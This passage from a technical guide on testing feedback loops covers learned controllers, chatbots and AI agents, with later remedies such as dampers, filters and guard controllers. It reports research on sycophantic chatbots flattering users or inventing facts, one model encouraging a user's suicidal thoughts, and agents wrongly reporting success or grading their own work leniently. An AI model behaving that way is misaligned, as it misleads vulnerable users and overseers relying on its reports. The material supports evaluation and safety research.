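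The experiment doesn't isolate the action error, because the larger wave would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states whatever the network did. To separate the two causes, a tester could also run the fixed network on the original small wave. If the joint still drifted into unfamiliar states, the network's commands would be responsible.

### Models that train on their own output

Some language models keep learning while they run by updating part of their parameters on the text they have just processed. If a model wrote that text itself, each update affects what it writes next. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied this feedback loop in three models, labelled 125M, 760M and 3B by size.

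Each run started with about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a human-written book and continued to about 128,000. The model wrote most of these tokens, in pieces of 1,024, and updated its parameters after every piece. At intervals, the researchers paused the run and measured how well the model predicted other human-written passages, then restored its state so that the measurement did not affect the run. For comparison, an identical model read its own text in the same way but discarded the updates.

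Keeping the updates made prediction worse by 3.01 nats in the 125M model, 6.00 in the 760M model and 0.40 in the 3B model. With each additional nat, the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability on average, so 3.01 nats is a factor of about 20. The models with and without updates stayed close together over the first 8,000 generated tokens, so a test of that length would have shown almost no difference.

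Three experimental conditions let the researchers locate the damage:

- In **fixed generation**, a frozen copy of the original model writes all the text, and a separate copy learns from it. The learner still trains on generated text after every piece, but its updates can't change what it will read later.
- In **recorded replay**, another model processes text saved from a run that had already gone wrong. It does so once without updates and once with them, so the text is identical both times.
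- In the **closed loop**, the model learns from its own text and then writes more.

| Condition (125M model) | Added prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Fixed generation | 0.05 |
| Recorded replay, reading only | 1.61 |
| Recorded replay, reading and updating | 3.87 |
| Closed loop | 3.01 |

Fixed generation, in which the updates could not affect later text, removed 98.3% of the damage in the 125M model and 98.8% in the 760M model. Training on generated text therefore did little harm under this condition. The parameters moved further from their starting values under fixed generation than in the closed loop, so the size of the updates does not explain the damage.

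In recorded replay of text that has already deteriorated, reading the text is harmful even without updates, and learning from it adds another 2.27 nats. The replay figures have a different baseline from the other two rows, so a tester can't divide the closed-loop damage into shares by subtracting one row from another.

Luo and colleagues also copied a model's complete state before a single update, then kept the update in one copy and discarded it in the other. In the closed loop, the average update improved prediction of the text it came from but worsened prediction of the next human-written passage. The harm from one update grew from 0.006 nats early in the run to 0.113 nats late in the run.

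The damage was also uneven. In a separate replay test, the average harm from learning a late passage was 0.75 nats, but the median was 0.006. All the passages that caused more than 0.5 nats of harm came from four of the 24 recorded runs. A tester who tried only two or three runs could easily have missed all four.

Human-written text reduced the damage more when it was spread evenly than when it arrived in bursts. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated pieces at even intervals left about 6% of the damage, while replacing the same amount in bursts left about 60%, because the model then learned from up to 12 of its own pieces in a row.

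The researchers also tried keeping an update only if it did not worsen prediction of a separate human-written passage. This removed nearly all the damage, mostly by rejecting updates. The 125M model kept 22 of 936 updates. On a stream of entirely human-written text, the same rule kept 89 of 113, so it still allowed useful learning.

### A staged test

A tester can use the same approach on other learned components by closing the loop one part at a time. Each stage takes more resources than the one before but can reveal failures that the earlier stages can't.

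| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test open loop on expert recordings | How often the component is wrong in familiar states | Whether errors accumulate or the system recovers |
| 2. Replay recordings of runs that the component controlled | Whether it makes more errors in the states it leads to | What its new outputs would have caused |
| 3. Close the loop in simulation | How often whole runs fail | Failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out |
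| 4. Disturb the state partway through a run | Whether the system recovers from states that are rare in ordinary runs | Recovery from other disturbances |
| 5. Measure how fast the deviation shrinks | How close the loop is to instability, before anything fails | The margin for larger deviations or in other states |

The first stage is still worth doing. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop tests as cheap and repeatable, and they can reveal a component's failures on familiar inputs without a simulator.

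In the second stage, the tester compares the component's error rates on recordings of runs that an expert controlled and runs that the component controlled. If the component has not controlled any runs yet, an earlier version or a short supervised trial can supply them. If the error rate is several times higher on the component's own runs, as Gao and colleagues found inside junctions, the first stage's results were too optimistic.

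A useful halfway step before full simulation is to replay recorded camera images but let the car's speed and position follow the planner's decisions. Zhu and colleagues used this for training and raised the closed-loop success rate to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for training in a full simulation, which took about 19 times as long per run. A tester can use the same method to find errors that accumulate through speed. It works only for a few seconds, until the car is too far from where the camera recorded the images.

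In full simulation, the result depends on the simulator as well as the component. One model in Gao and colleagues' study passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. The five models whose developers had used one of the simulators for training or published results passed 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the others. The tester should therefore use at least one simulator that the developers did not use.

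The simulated runs also need to cover the conditions the system will meet in service. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft, in runs of 1,500 images. The network was trained on images taken at nine in the morning. It did well until about one in the afternoon, but then its success rate fell sharply, apparently because the wing's shadow fell on the runway.

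To disturb the state, the tester saves the complete simulation partway through a run and continues it twice with the same random events, once unchanged and once with a small push. Any difference between the two runs is due to the push. The tester should repeat this at several points in the run, because Gao and colleagues' cars recovered on the approach to the junction but not inside it, and Luo and colleagues' updates did more harm later in the run. The tester should also vary the direction of the push, because two of the driving models failed only when the researchers turned the car toward the inside of the bend, and another failed only when they turned it toward the outside.

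Suppose the push turns a car by 4 degrees, and the two runs differ by 1.3 degrees after five passes round the loop. Each pass has multiplied the deviation by about 0.8. By Lippi's formula, a network that adds a steady error of 0.5 degrees on every pass would leave the car 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 degrees off course. If the factor were 0.95, the same network would leave it 10 degrees off. As with other loops, the tester should repeat the measurement with larger pushes. For a small controller, reachability analysis can sometimes cover every push up to a stated size.

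The test disturbances should differ from any the developers used in training. Gao and colleagues trained a simple lane-keeping model to turn. Training on recordings of human drives raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%. Further training, which included corrections for states the model itself had reached, raised it to 76%. They then pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to return. It recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model that had trained equally long without them. A test with the same pushes would have shown this large improvement in recovery, but the model was no better at ordinary turns in any of the three simulators.

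## Testing chatbots and AI agents over long runs

A chatbot writes each reply from its context, which is the text of the conversation so far plus any instructions and saved notes. The reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so a mistake or a change of tone can influence the rest of the conversation. The reply also changes what the user thinks and writes. The state of this system therefore includes both the context and the user, and a tester who opens a new chat window resets only the context.

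These two feedback paths can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose 60% of any deviation in a reply carries over to the next one because the chatbot reads its own earlier text, and the user's reaction carries over another 50%. The deviation would die away with either path alone, but together they give a loop gain of 1.1, so it grows about fourfold in 15 turns. A tester who sends a fixed list of messages removes the path through the user, measures a gain of 0.6, and would see the deviation almost vanish over the same 15 turns.

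### Drift away from the assistant's character

Developers train language models to answer in the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved away from that character, a change they call persona drift. They averaged the numbers each model computed internally while it answered normally, and did the same while it played many roles, such as a gamer or an oracle. The difference between the two averages gave them a scale for placing any later reply.

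Other AI models then played the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The replies stayed close to the assistant's end of the scale in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three tested models, regardless of which of the three other models played the user.

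To test whether drift makes harmful replies more likely, the researchers had a model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the scale, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift is not harmful in itself, so a tester who uses the distance as a warning sign still has to check the replies. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

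The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So if this kind of drift reinforces itself, it probably does so mainly through what the user writes. The study doesn't establish how much it reinforces itself. Lu and colleagues gave each simulated user a backstory and a topic, so a troubled user might have raised more painful subjects whatever the model wrote. A tester could check by having the same simulated users talk to an assistant that doesn't drift and comparing their messages in the two sets of conversations.

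A model's own earlier output also affects its later behaviour. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a study of three model families and six datasets, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found that a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation tends to persist.

### Patterns that conversations settle into

An attractor is a state or pattern toward which a system moves from many starting points. To look for attractors in conversation, Ko and Geiping (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers so that similar replies would have similar numbers.

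When models debated their own copies, the conversations started close together but separated over time, with each model moving toward its own characteristic region. Repeated runs ended in similar places. The score meant to show that the regions are separate is above 1 for every model, but this proves little because the formula gives more than 1 even for two regions that coincide. Differences in style are clearer evidence. For example, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model.

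When different models talked to each other, their replies became more similar, but some models shifted more than others. GPT-4.1 nano's final replies moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku's moved about a quarter of the way. Replies also moved substantially in other directions, so a tester can't predict how two agents will behave together by averaging how each behaves with its own copy.

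The models' opinions did not steadily become more extreme. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the topic. When sides were assigned, some models softened, some changed sides and some held firm. Other conversations do reach an extreme. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

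Testers may also want to know how easily a stray piece of text can move a conversation out of its pattern. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps, mostly using the small model GPT-4o mini, and inserted text partway through. When the inserted text was about 40 tokens long, or roughly 30 words, half of the runs ended in a different pattern from an untouched run with the same start. But 35% of pairs of untouched runs with the same start also ended in different patterns, because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the inserted text added only about 15 percentage points.

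How often the change lasted depended on how much of the conversation the system kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens pushed the model out of its original pattern for the rest of the run in about 36% of runs. When it kept the whole conversation, this happened in about 50% of runs with 400 tokens and 75% to 80% with 1,500. Shortening the context to save money therefore changes the system being tested.

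### How flattery can mislead a rational user

After long conversations with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they have made a great mathematical discovery or are living in a false universe. Researchers call this delusional spiralling, and many blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could cause this even in a user who reasons perfectly.

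Their simulated user starts out undecided between a true and a false answer to a question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The probability of stating the false one equals the user's current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
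3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a flattering reply gives the strongest support for the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to weigh new evidence.

A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of an answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each fact that supports it. Once the user has seen 12 more facts supporting the falsehood than the truth, the odds are 130 to 1, so the user is more than 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

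With an impartial chatbot, 40% of the reported facts support the falsehood whatever the user believes, so fewer than 1% of users spiral within 100 rounds. With a chatbot that always flatters, the chance that a reported fact supports the falsehood equals the user's confidence in it. That chance is 50% for the first report. If the first three reports support the falsehood, the user becomes 77% confident in it, and the next report has a 77% chance of supporting it too. Half of these users end up certain of the truth and half end up certain of the falsehood.

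### Why truthful chatbots and warned users still spiral

Suppose the chatbot may report only true facts but still chooses the one that flatters. If the user states the false opinion, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the user states the true opinion, the chatbot reports a fact for the falsehood only when both facts support it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). If p is the user's confidence in the falsehood, the share of reports that support it is

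0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This exceeds one half when p is above 71%, so above that threshold the user tends to become surer of the falsehood. Below it, the user tends to return to the truth. The threshold is similar to the broomstick's point of no return, except that a user can cross it in either direction by chance.

The table gives this turning point for chatbots that flatter in only some of their replies, calculated from Chandra and colleagues' settings.

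| Share of replies that flatter | Turning point if the chatbot may invent facts | Turning point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Barring false statements therefore helps, but it leaves the feedback loop in place because the chatbot's choice of fact still depends on the user's opinion. Even where there is no turning point, flattery weakens the pull toward the truth, so more users reach 99% confidence in a false belief by chance. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of flattery, a truthful chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements showing that leading models flatter in 50% to 70% of replies.

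In a control with the loop cut, the chatbot invented facts at random instead of to please the user. If it invents every fact, each report is a coin toss, and about 23% of users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. With the chatbot that always flatters, 50% do. Invented facts are thus harmful even without the feedback, which roughly doubles the share of users misled.

The other remedy is to warn the user. A warned user knows how flattery works but not how often this chatbot does it, and estimates that from its replies. Agreement then strengthens the user's belief by less, but still strengthens it. Suppose the user knows that a truthful chatbot flatters in half of its replies. The chatbot will support the user's opinion 72% of the time if the opinion is right and 52% of the time if it is wrong, so each supporting fact multiplies the odds that the opinion is right by 0.72/0.52,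 or 1.38, instead of 1.5.

In the simulations, the warning greatly reduced the number of spirals. A chatbot that could invent facts still led to more spirals than an impartial one when 10% to 50% of its replies were flattering. Above 50%, spirals became rarer because the user noticed the flattery. For warned users, a flattering chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that invented facts, probably because flattery is harder to recognise when it consists of selected truths.

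The remaining risk is small for an ideal reasoner who understands the chatbot correctly, because they should be wrong only about 1% of the time when they are 99% sure. If they start undecided, their chance of a catastrophic spiral is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of flattery they think possible. But even a 0.1% risk would affect a million people if a billion used the chatbot.

Real people differ from the simulated user in ways that could raise or lower this risk. They make reasoning errors, but they also talk to friends and doctors, while the simulated user learns only from the chatbot. A company therefore can't use the simulations to determine how many of its users will spiral.

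### Flattery as a loop gain

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat the same problem more like control engineers. They describe the user's belief with a single number, H, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the false answer. It is zero when the user is undecided. For a user with no initial leaning,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the push from flattery. Its strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The second term is the user's natural tendency to return to being undecided, with strength set by r. For small H, sinh(H) is close to H, so a slight leaning grows if a is more than 2r and dies away if it is less. The ratio a/(2r) therefore acts as the loop gain, with the usual threshold at 1.

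Suppose r is 0.5, so the threshold is a = 1. If the chatbot's echo is 1.5 and the user's fondness for flattery is 0.6, then a is 0.9 and a slight suspicion fades. If the fondness rises to 1, a is 1.5, and the same suspicion grows until the user is about 84% confident. If a is 2, the user's confidence settles at about 90%.

Both theories predict that selected truths strengthen the loop, but they differ on the effect of warnings. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a warned user's fondness for flattery is close to zero, so the gain is too. Chandra and colleagues calculate how much a perfectly rational user should discount a chatbot's agreement, and find that it still has some influence. Neither paper tests its theory on people.

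### Evidence from real users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about real users. It analyses 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. Most of the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' majority view 78% of the time on a sample of 560.

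A feedback loop would produce some of these patterns. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. But these are correlations, and an engaged user might both write such messages and stay longer. The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how common spirals are or how much of the harm the chatbots caused.

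One participant had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many new conversations. Because the participant carried the state from one session to the next, clearing the chatbot's memory in between would not have stopped the feedback loop.

Half of the 4,761 conversations in the logs had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a few were extremely long. A test of typical length would miss those, and even one as long as the longest conversation would miss anything that built up over hundreds of conversations.

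Chatbots can also improve mental health. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot designed for therapy than on a waiting list. No comparable trial seems to have measured whether long conversations cause delusions.

### When an agent's mistakes stay in its context

An AI agent's context contains its own past actions, including its mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. If each mistake also makes later ones more likely, the total depends on the loop gain, which is the average number of further mistakes that each one directly causes. With a loop gain of 0.3, ten original mistakes lead to a total of 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14. With a loop gain of 0.9, the total is 100.

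*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making mistakes causes language models to make more. Each model had a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. The researchers judged each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

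The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all these answers were correct, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start because the context had become long. Wrong answers lowered accuracy further. The largest models lost little accuracy from a long context, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was correct.

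Similar effects appear in more realistic tasks. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions into the history of an agent doing simulated household chores, without changing anything in the simulated house. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by more than 4 percentage points, and three lowered it by more than 8. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a command immediately after seeing it fail.

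Other evidence is weaker because difficult tasks cause both early and late mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about much of the research it reviews. One of the stronger results it cites compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After an unusual step, the next step was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

The strongest recent models can also learn from their failures. In *LEAF* (2026), language models controlled robots and could retry a task after failing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 86% of the time when its failed attempts stayed in its context and 62% when each retry started afresh. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of a different type.

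These results may differ partly because the model in Sinha and colleagues' task had no sign that an earlier answer was wrong, whereas the robots could learn from what had happened. An agent can still notice something odd and explain it away, as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 did in 69% of the cases where they wrongly reported success in *LEAF*. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of the history for each agent and task by comparing how the agent performs with its own history and with a corrected one.

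Starting every test with a clean history can also hide a weakness. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents in a simulated stock market kept to their assigned goal. Newer models consistently kept to it in the original test, but they often drifted when their context already contained drift from the goal.

### A memory filled by a lenient grader

Some agents save their past work and consult it in later tasks. If the agent also grades that work, it may save a wrong answer as a good example, copy it later and save the result as another good example. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) calculates the long-run result of this loop.

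Let p be the share of the agent's trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is

e = e0 + κp

where e0 is its error rate with a clean memory and κ is how strongly bad memories affect it. The grader accepts a share ℓ of wrong answers and a share s of correct ones. Among the new memories it accepts, the share that are wrong is

q = eℓ/(eℓ + (1 − e)s)

As new memories accumulate, p moves toward q until it settles at a fixed point, where the new memories are wrong as often as the old ones.

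The researchers measured these quantities in an agent that answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent consulted the four most similar past cases. It accepted 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones. Its error rate was 32% when the cases it consulted were clean, and κ was 0.38.

With a clean memory, 28% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If 28% of the whole memory were wrong, the error rate would rise to 43%, and 39% of the next accepted answers would be wrong. In later rounds, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise to 43%, then 44%, and settle at about 45%. In the real agent, 42% of trusted memories were wrong.

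A small disturbance to the fixed point dies away if the loop gain, κℓs/(e(ℓ − s) + s)², is below 1. The measured agent's loop gain is about 0.38, so the fixed point is stable. The table repeats the calculation for other values of κ, with everything else unchanged.

| Effect of bad memories (κ) | Share of trusted memories that end up wrong | Loop gain at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 35% | 0.19 |
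| 0.38 (measured) | 45% | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 56% | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 72% | 0.65 |
| 0.68 | 100% | 0.81 |

The loop gain is below 1 in every row, including the one where every trusted memory is wrong, so a tester who checks only for stability would pass all six agents, even though some settle at an unacceptable level.

The close match between 45% and 42% is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. The real agent got about 46% of questions wrong, and with this grader, that error rate makes 42% of trusted cases in memory wrong, whatever caused the errors. The value of κ is also a correlation. An agent that struggles with one type of question will have bad memories of that type and keep failing at it, even if the memories do no harm. Asadolahi and colleagues reduced this problem by showing that κ remained positive among easy, moderate and hard questions.

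Their direct intervention is better evidence. When they lowered the grades of memories that showed signs of error, such as a query that crashed, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. An agent without memory scored 52.4%, so even the contaminated memory helped slightly.

### Designing a long-session test

To test for these effects, a tester needs simulated users who react to what they read. Each should have a goal, some beliefs and a level of confidence in them, which the chatbot's replies can change. For an agent, the tester needs an environment that the agent's actions can change, such as a database that keeps the agent's edits.

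Test sessions should be as long as the longest sessions users commonly have. The tester should carry over the chatbot's memory and the simulated user's beliefs from one session to the next. The earlier rules for run length also apply.

The tester asks the same probe question at set points, such as turns 1, 20 and 100. For a user who believes they have made a discovery in physics, it might be "How likely is this theory to be correct?" The tester should save the conversation, put the question to a copy and then discard the copy. Otherwise the question becomes part of the context and may make the chatbot's later replies more realistic. The tester can also ask the simulated user how confident they are, since a chatbot can answer the probe sensibly while its ordinary replies mislead the user.

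The same conversations then need controls in which one feedback path is cut.

| What the tester changes | Path this cuts |
|---|---|
| The chatbot receives messages that the simulated user wrote to a steadier chatbot | Through the user |
| A corrected or neutral version replaces the chatbot's earlier replies | Through the chatbot's own text |
| The tester clears saved notes before each session | Through memory |
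| Nothing (the tester repeats the conversation with the same start) | None, so this measures chance variation |

The first control is imperfect because the messages won't always fit the replies, and the mismatch can itself disturb the chatbot.

Results should be broken down by turn. Suppose a tester runs 200 sessions with the loop closed and 200 with the path through the user cut, and counts how often the chatbot endorses a false belief:

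| Turn | Loop closed | Path through the user cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 9% | 2% |

The closed-loop results average about 4%, which doesn't show the growth or its cause. At turn 100, the difference between 9% and 2% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should follow the same sessions from turn to turn instead of comparing short sessions with long ones, because people who have long conversations often discuss different subjects from people who have short ones.

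Ghosh and colleagues suggest a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. The tester starts separate conversations about the same question, with some users leaning slightly one way and some the other. If the chatbot gives each group evidence for the side that group already favors, it may be amplifying its users' existing beliefs.

### Single-turn attacks and replayed conversations

Single-turn adversarial prompts test the worst case without feedback. They take few resources to run and can be very effective. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, prompts that told a model to play a harmful character produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character. Public chatbots need this test, but a chatbot that refuses every such prompt may still reinforce a false belief over 100 ordinary messages.

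Replayed conversations contain messages from real people, with the spelling mistakes, changes of subject and silences that a simulated user may lack. However, those people were answering a different chatbot. If the new chatbot gently questions a theory at turn 5, the recorded user still thanks it for its enthusiasm at turn 6. From then on the test is open-loop, so it can't show whether the new chatbot would have prevented the spiral.

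A tester can still use a recording to supply a realistic starting state. The new chatbot receives the first 200 messages of a conversation that went wrong and writes the next reply. This tests whether it challenges a belief that another chatbot has already strengthened. A simulated user can then replace the real one, so that the chatbot's replies again affect what the user writes next.

### How far to trust simulated users

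Several studies have compared simulated users with people, mostly on customer-service tasks such as returning a purchase. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

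*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong. Many of them also rated the agent more generously. Tests of spiralling that use simulated users could therefore overstate the danger, because a user who rarely objects may go along with a false idea that a real person would reject. They could also understate it, since a group of similar users is unlikely to represent the few people who are most vulnerable.

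Checking the simulator is difficult too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made simulated users favour one agent. The bias changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four sets of checks detected it.

Simulated users are therefore better for comparing versions of a chatbot, or for finding which feedback path causes a problem, than for estimating how many real people the chatbot will harm. Even a comparison needs several different simulators, as in Lu and colleagues' study. If a new version does better with one simulated user and worse with another, the tester can't yet say which version is safer.

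The two halves of the loop also need different evidence. To measure how strongly a chatbot echoes its users, the tester can send it the same question with different levels of stated confidence and compare the replies. Measuring how people react to those replies does require volunteers. Deliberately giving people delusions would be unethical, but a short study could measure how much the chatbot's agreement changes volunteers' confidence about something harmless, such as which of two rivers is longer. People who are isolated or unwell may react much more strongly, so the tester should treat the result as a lower estimate for them.

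## Reducing loop gain and monitoring in service

Once testers have found a dangerous loop, engineers can lower its gain, keep its actuators away from their limits, clear its state or switch to another controller. Each remedy can fail, and most have drawbacks in ordinary use.

### Adding damping to the Millennium Bridge

After the bridge closed, Arup considered stiffening it to make it sway at a higher frequency, but this would have changed its appearance too much, so they added damping instead. The University of Manchester's *Reducing footbridge vibrations induced by walking* describes the 37 viscous dampers, most of them beneath the deck. When the deck sways, it moves pistons through a thick fluid, which turns the movement into heat.

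By the earlier calculation, each percentage point of damping offsets about 98 walkers on the north span. A full span of perhaps 700 people would therefore need about 7.2% damping. If the dampers raised the total to 10%, for example, the critical crowd would be about 975 walkers, and a full span would still leave a margin of about 2.8 percentage points.

In *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Taylor reports that the sideways acceleration reached a quarter of the acceleration of gravity before the repair. The paper also reports tests with up to 2,000 people. Taylor is president of the company that made the dampers, but the bridge has had no significant vibration since it reopened in February 2002, which supports the claim that they work. The repair cost about £5 million and kept the bridge closed for most of two years, but the dampers don't obstruct people crossing.

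Dampers can wear out, and these move almost constantly. Klembczyk, in *Dynamics of Civil Structures, Volume 2*, gives their design life as about 2 billion cycles over 50 years, more than one a second, and reports that inspections found no degradation. Without inspections, a loss of damping would be hard to notice. If damping fell from 10% to 7%, the critical crowd would drop to about 680, fewer than the span can hold, but a crowd of 200 would feel no difference. Engineers could detect the loss by pushing the empty span and timing how long a small sway takes to halve, which would be 1.5 seconds instead of 1.1.

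### Filters and the delay they add

A filter weakens the frequencies that a loop amplifies, as Bell's new filter does for the 525's collective lever. The National Research Council reports that filters reduced or eliminated oscillations at around 3 Hz in the Boeing 777 and the CH-53E, a large helicopter. But the filters delayed the aircraft's response to the pilot.

Suppose engineers set the simplest kind of low-pass filter to let through only a fifth of any movement at 6 Hz. At 1 Hz, the frequency at which the pilot is controlling the aircraft, this filter lets through 77% of the movement and delays it by 0.11 seconds. In the hovering test described earlier, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds was enough to make a helicopter tend to oscillate, so a filter that suppresses a vibration at 6 Hz could cause a slower one. If the vibration were at 3 Hz, a filter that reduced it by the same proportion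 would add a delay of 0.16 seconds at 1 Hz. The council expects this problem to grow as lighter, more flexible aircraft vibrate at lower frequencies.

A notch filter removes only a narrow band of frequencies and adds much less delay, but it can miss the vibration if its frequency changes. A notch about 1.4 Hz wide, centred on 6.8 Hz, the frequency of the 525's scissors mode at full rotor speed, would completely remove movement at that frequency and delay movements at 1 Hz by only 0.005 seconds. It would still let through two thirds of the movement at 6.2 Hz, the mode's frequency during the accident.

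### Keeping commands within an actuator's limits

For rate limits, the council prefers designs in which commands can never exceed the actuator's maximum speed. Suppose a control surface can move at 60 degrees a second, and the designers reserve 20 degrees a second for automatic stabilisation. At 0.67 Hz, the pilot's commands must then stay within about ±9.5 degrees instead of ±14, so the aircraft is less agile. The software has to make the commands smaller, because if it only slowed them down, the surface would reverse late, just as it does when the actuator reaches its own limit.

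Integrator windup also causes delay. Many controllers add up past errors so that a small but persistent error eventually gets a full correction. If the actuator is at its limit, the sum keeps growing to no effect. Suppose a control surface stops at 20 degrees while the command climbs by 10 degrees a second for three more seconds, to 50. When the error reverses, the command takes three seconds to return to 20, and the surface doesn't move until then. Capping the sum at the limit, with some room left for stabilisation, prevents this.

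### Clearing the state

A reset ends a run before a deviation has time to grow. In the earlier example, where a deviation of 0.1% takes 62 passes to exceed a 2% limit, a reset every 40 passes keeps it below about 0.7%. If the loop gain rises from 1.05 to 1.10, the deviation passes the limit on the 32nd pass, before the first reset. Engineers therefore have to base the reset interval on the highest loop gain they expect.

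A reset also has to clear every place where the loop stores its state, including any text that users carry from one conversation to the next.

Clearing the state also discards useful information. The database agent in the previous section, for instance, did slightly better with its contaminated memory than with no memory, and lowering the grades of suspicious memories worked better than deleting them all would have.

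### Handing control to a simpler controller

When engineers cannot verify a complex component, they can add a guard, which is a simple, thoroughly verified program that checks the component's behaviour while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend guards in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* for cases where an answer is easier to check than to produce. A guard can do its job without tracking everything inside the system. For example, operators can monitor a reactor core with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity.

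If the guard finds a problem, it can hand control to a backup, but it has to do so while the backup can still recover. Suppose a learned controller is balancing the broomstick under a steady push of 0.3, with the original controller as backup. The stick has settled at 0.3, and the backup can recover from any deviation below 0.7. The table shows how long the guard has to hand over control if the learned controller fails.

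| Deviation at which the guard acts | Time left if the learned controller stops pushing | Time left if it pushes the wrong way at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

At the X-29's fastest rate of divergence, 0.36 time units is 0.06 seconds. A lower threshold leaves more time but causes more unnecessary handovers, and the system loses any advantage of the learned controller during each one.

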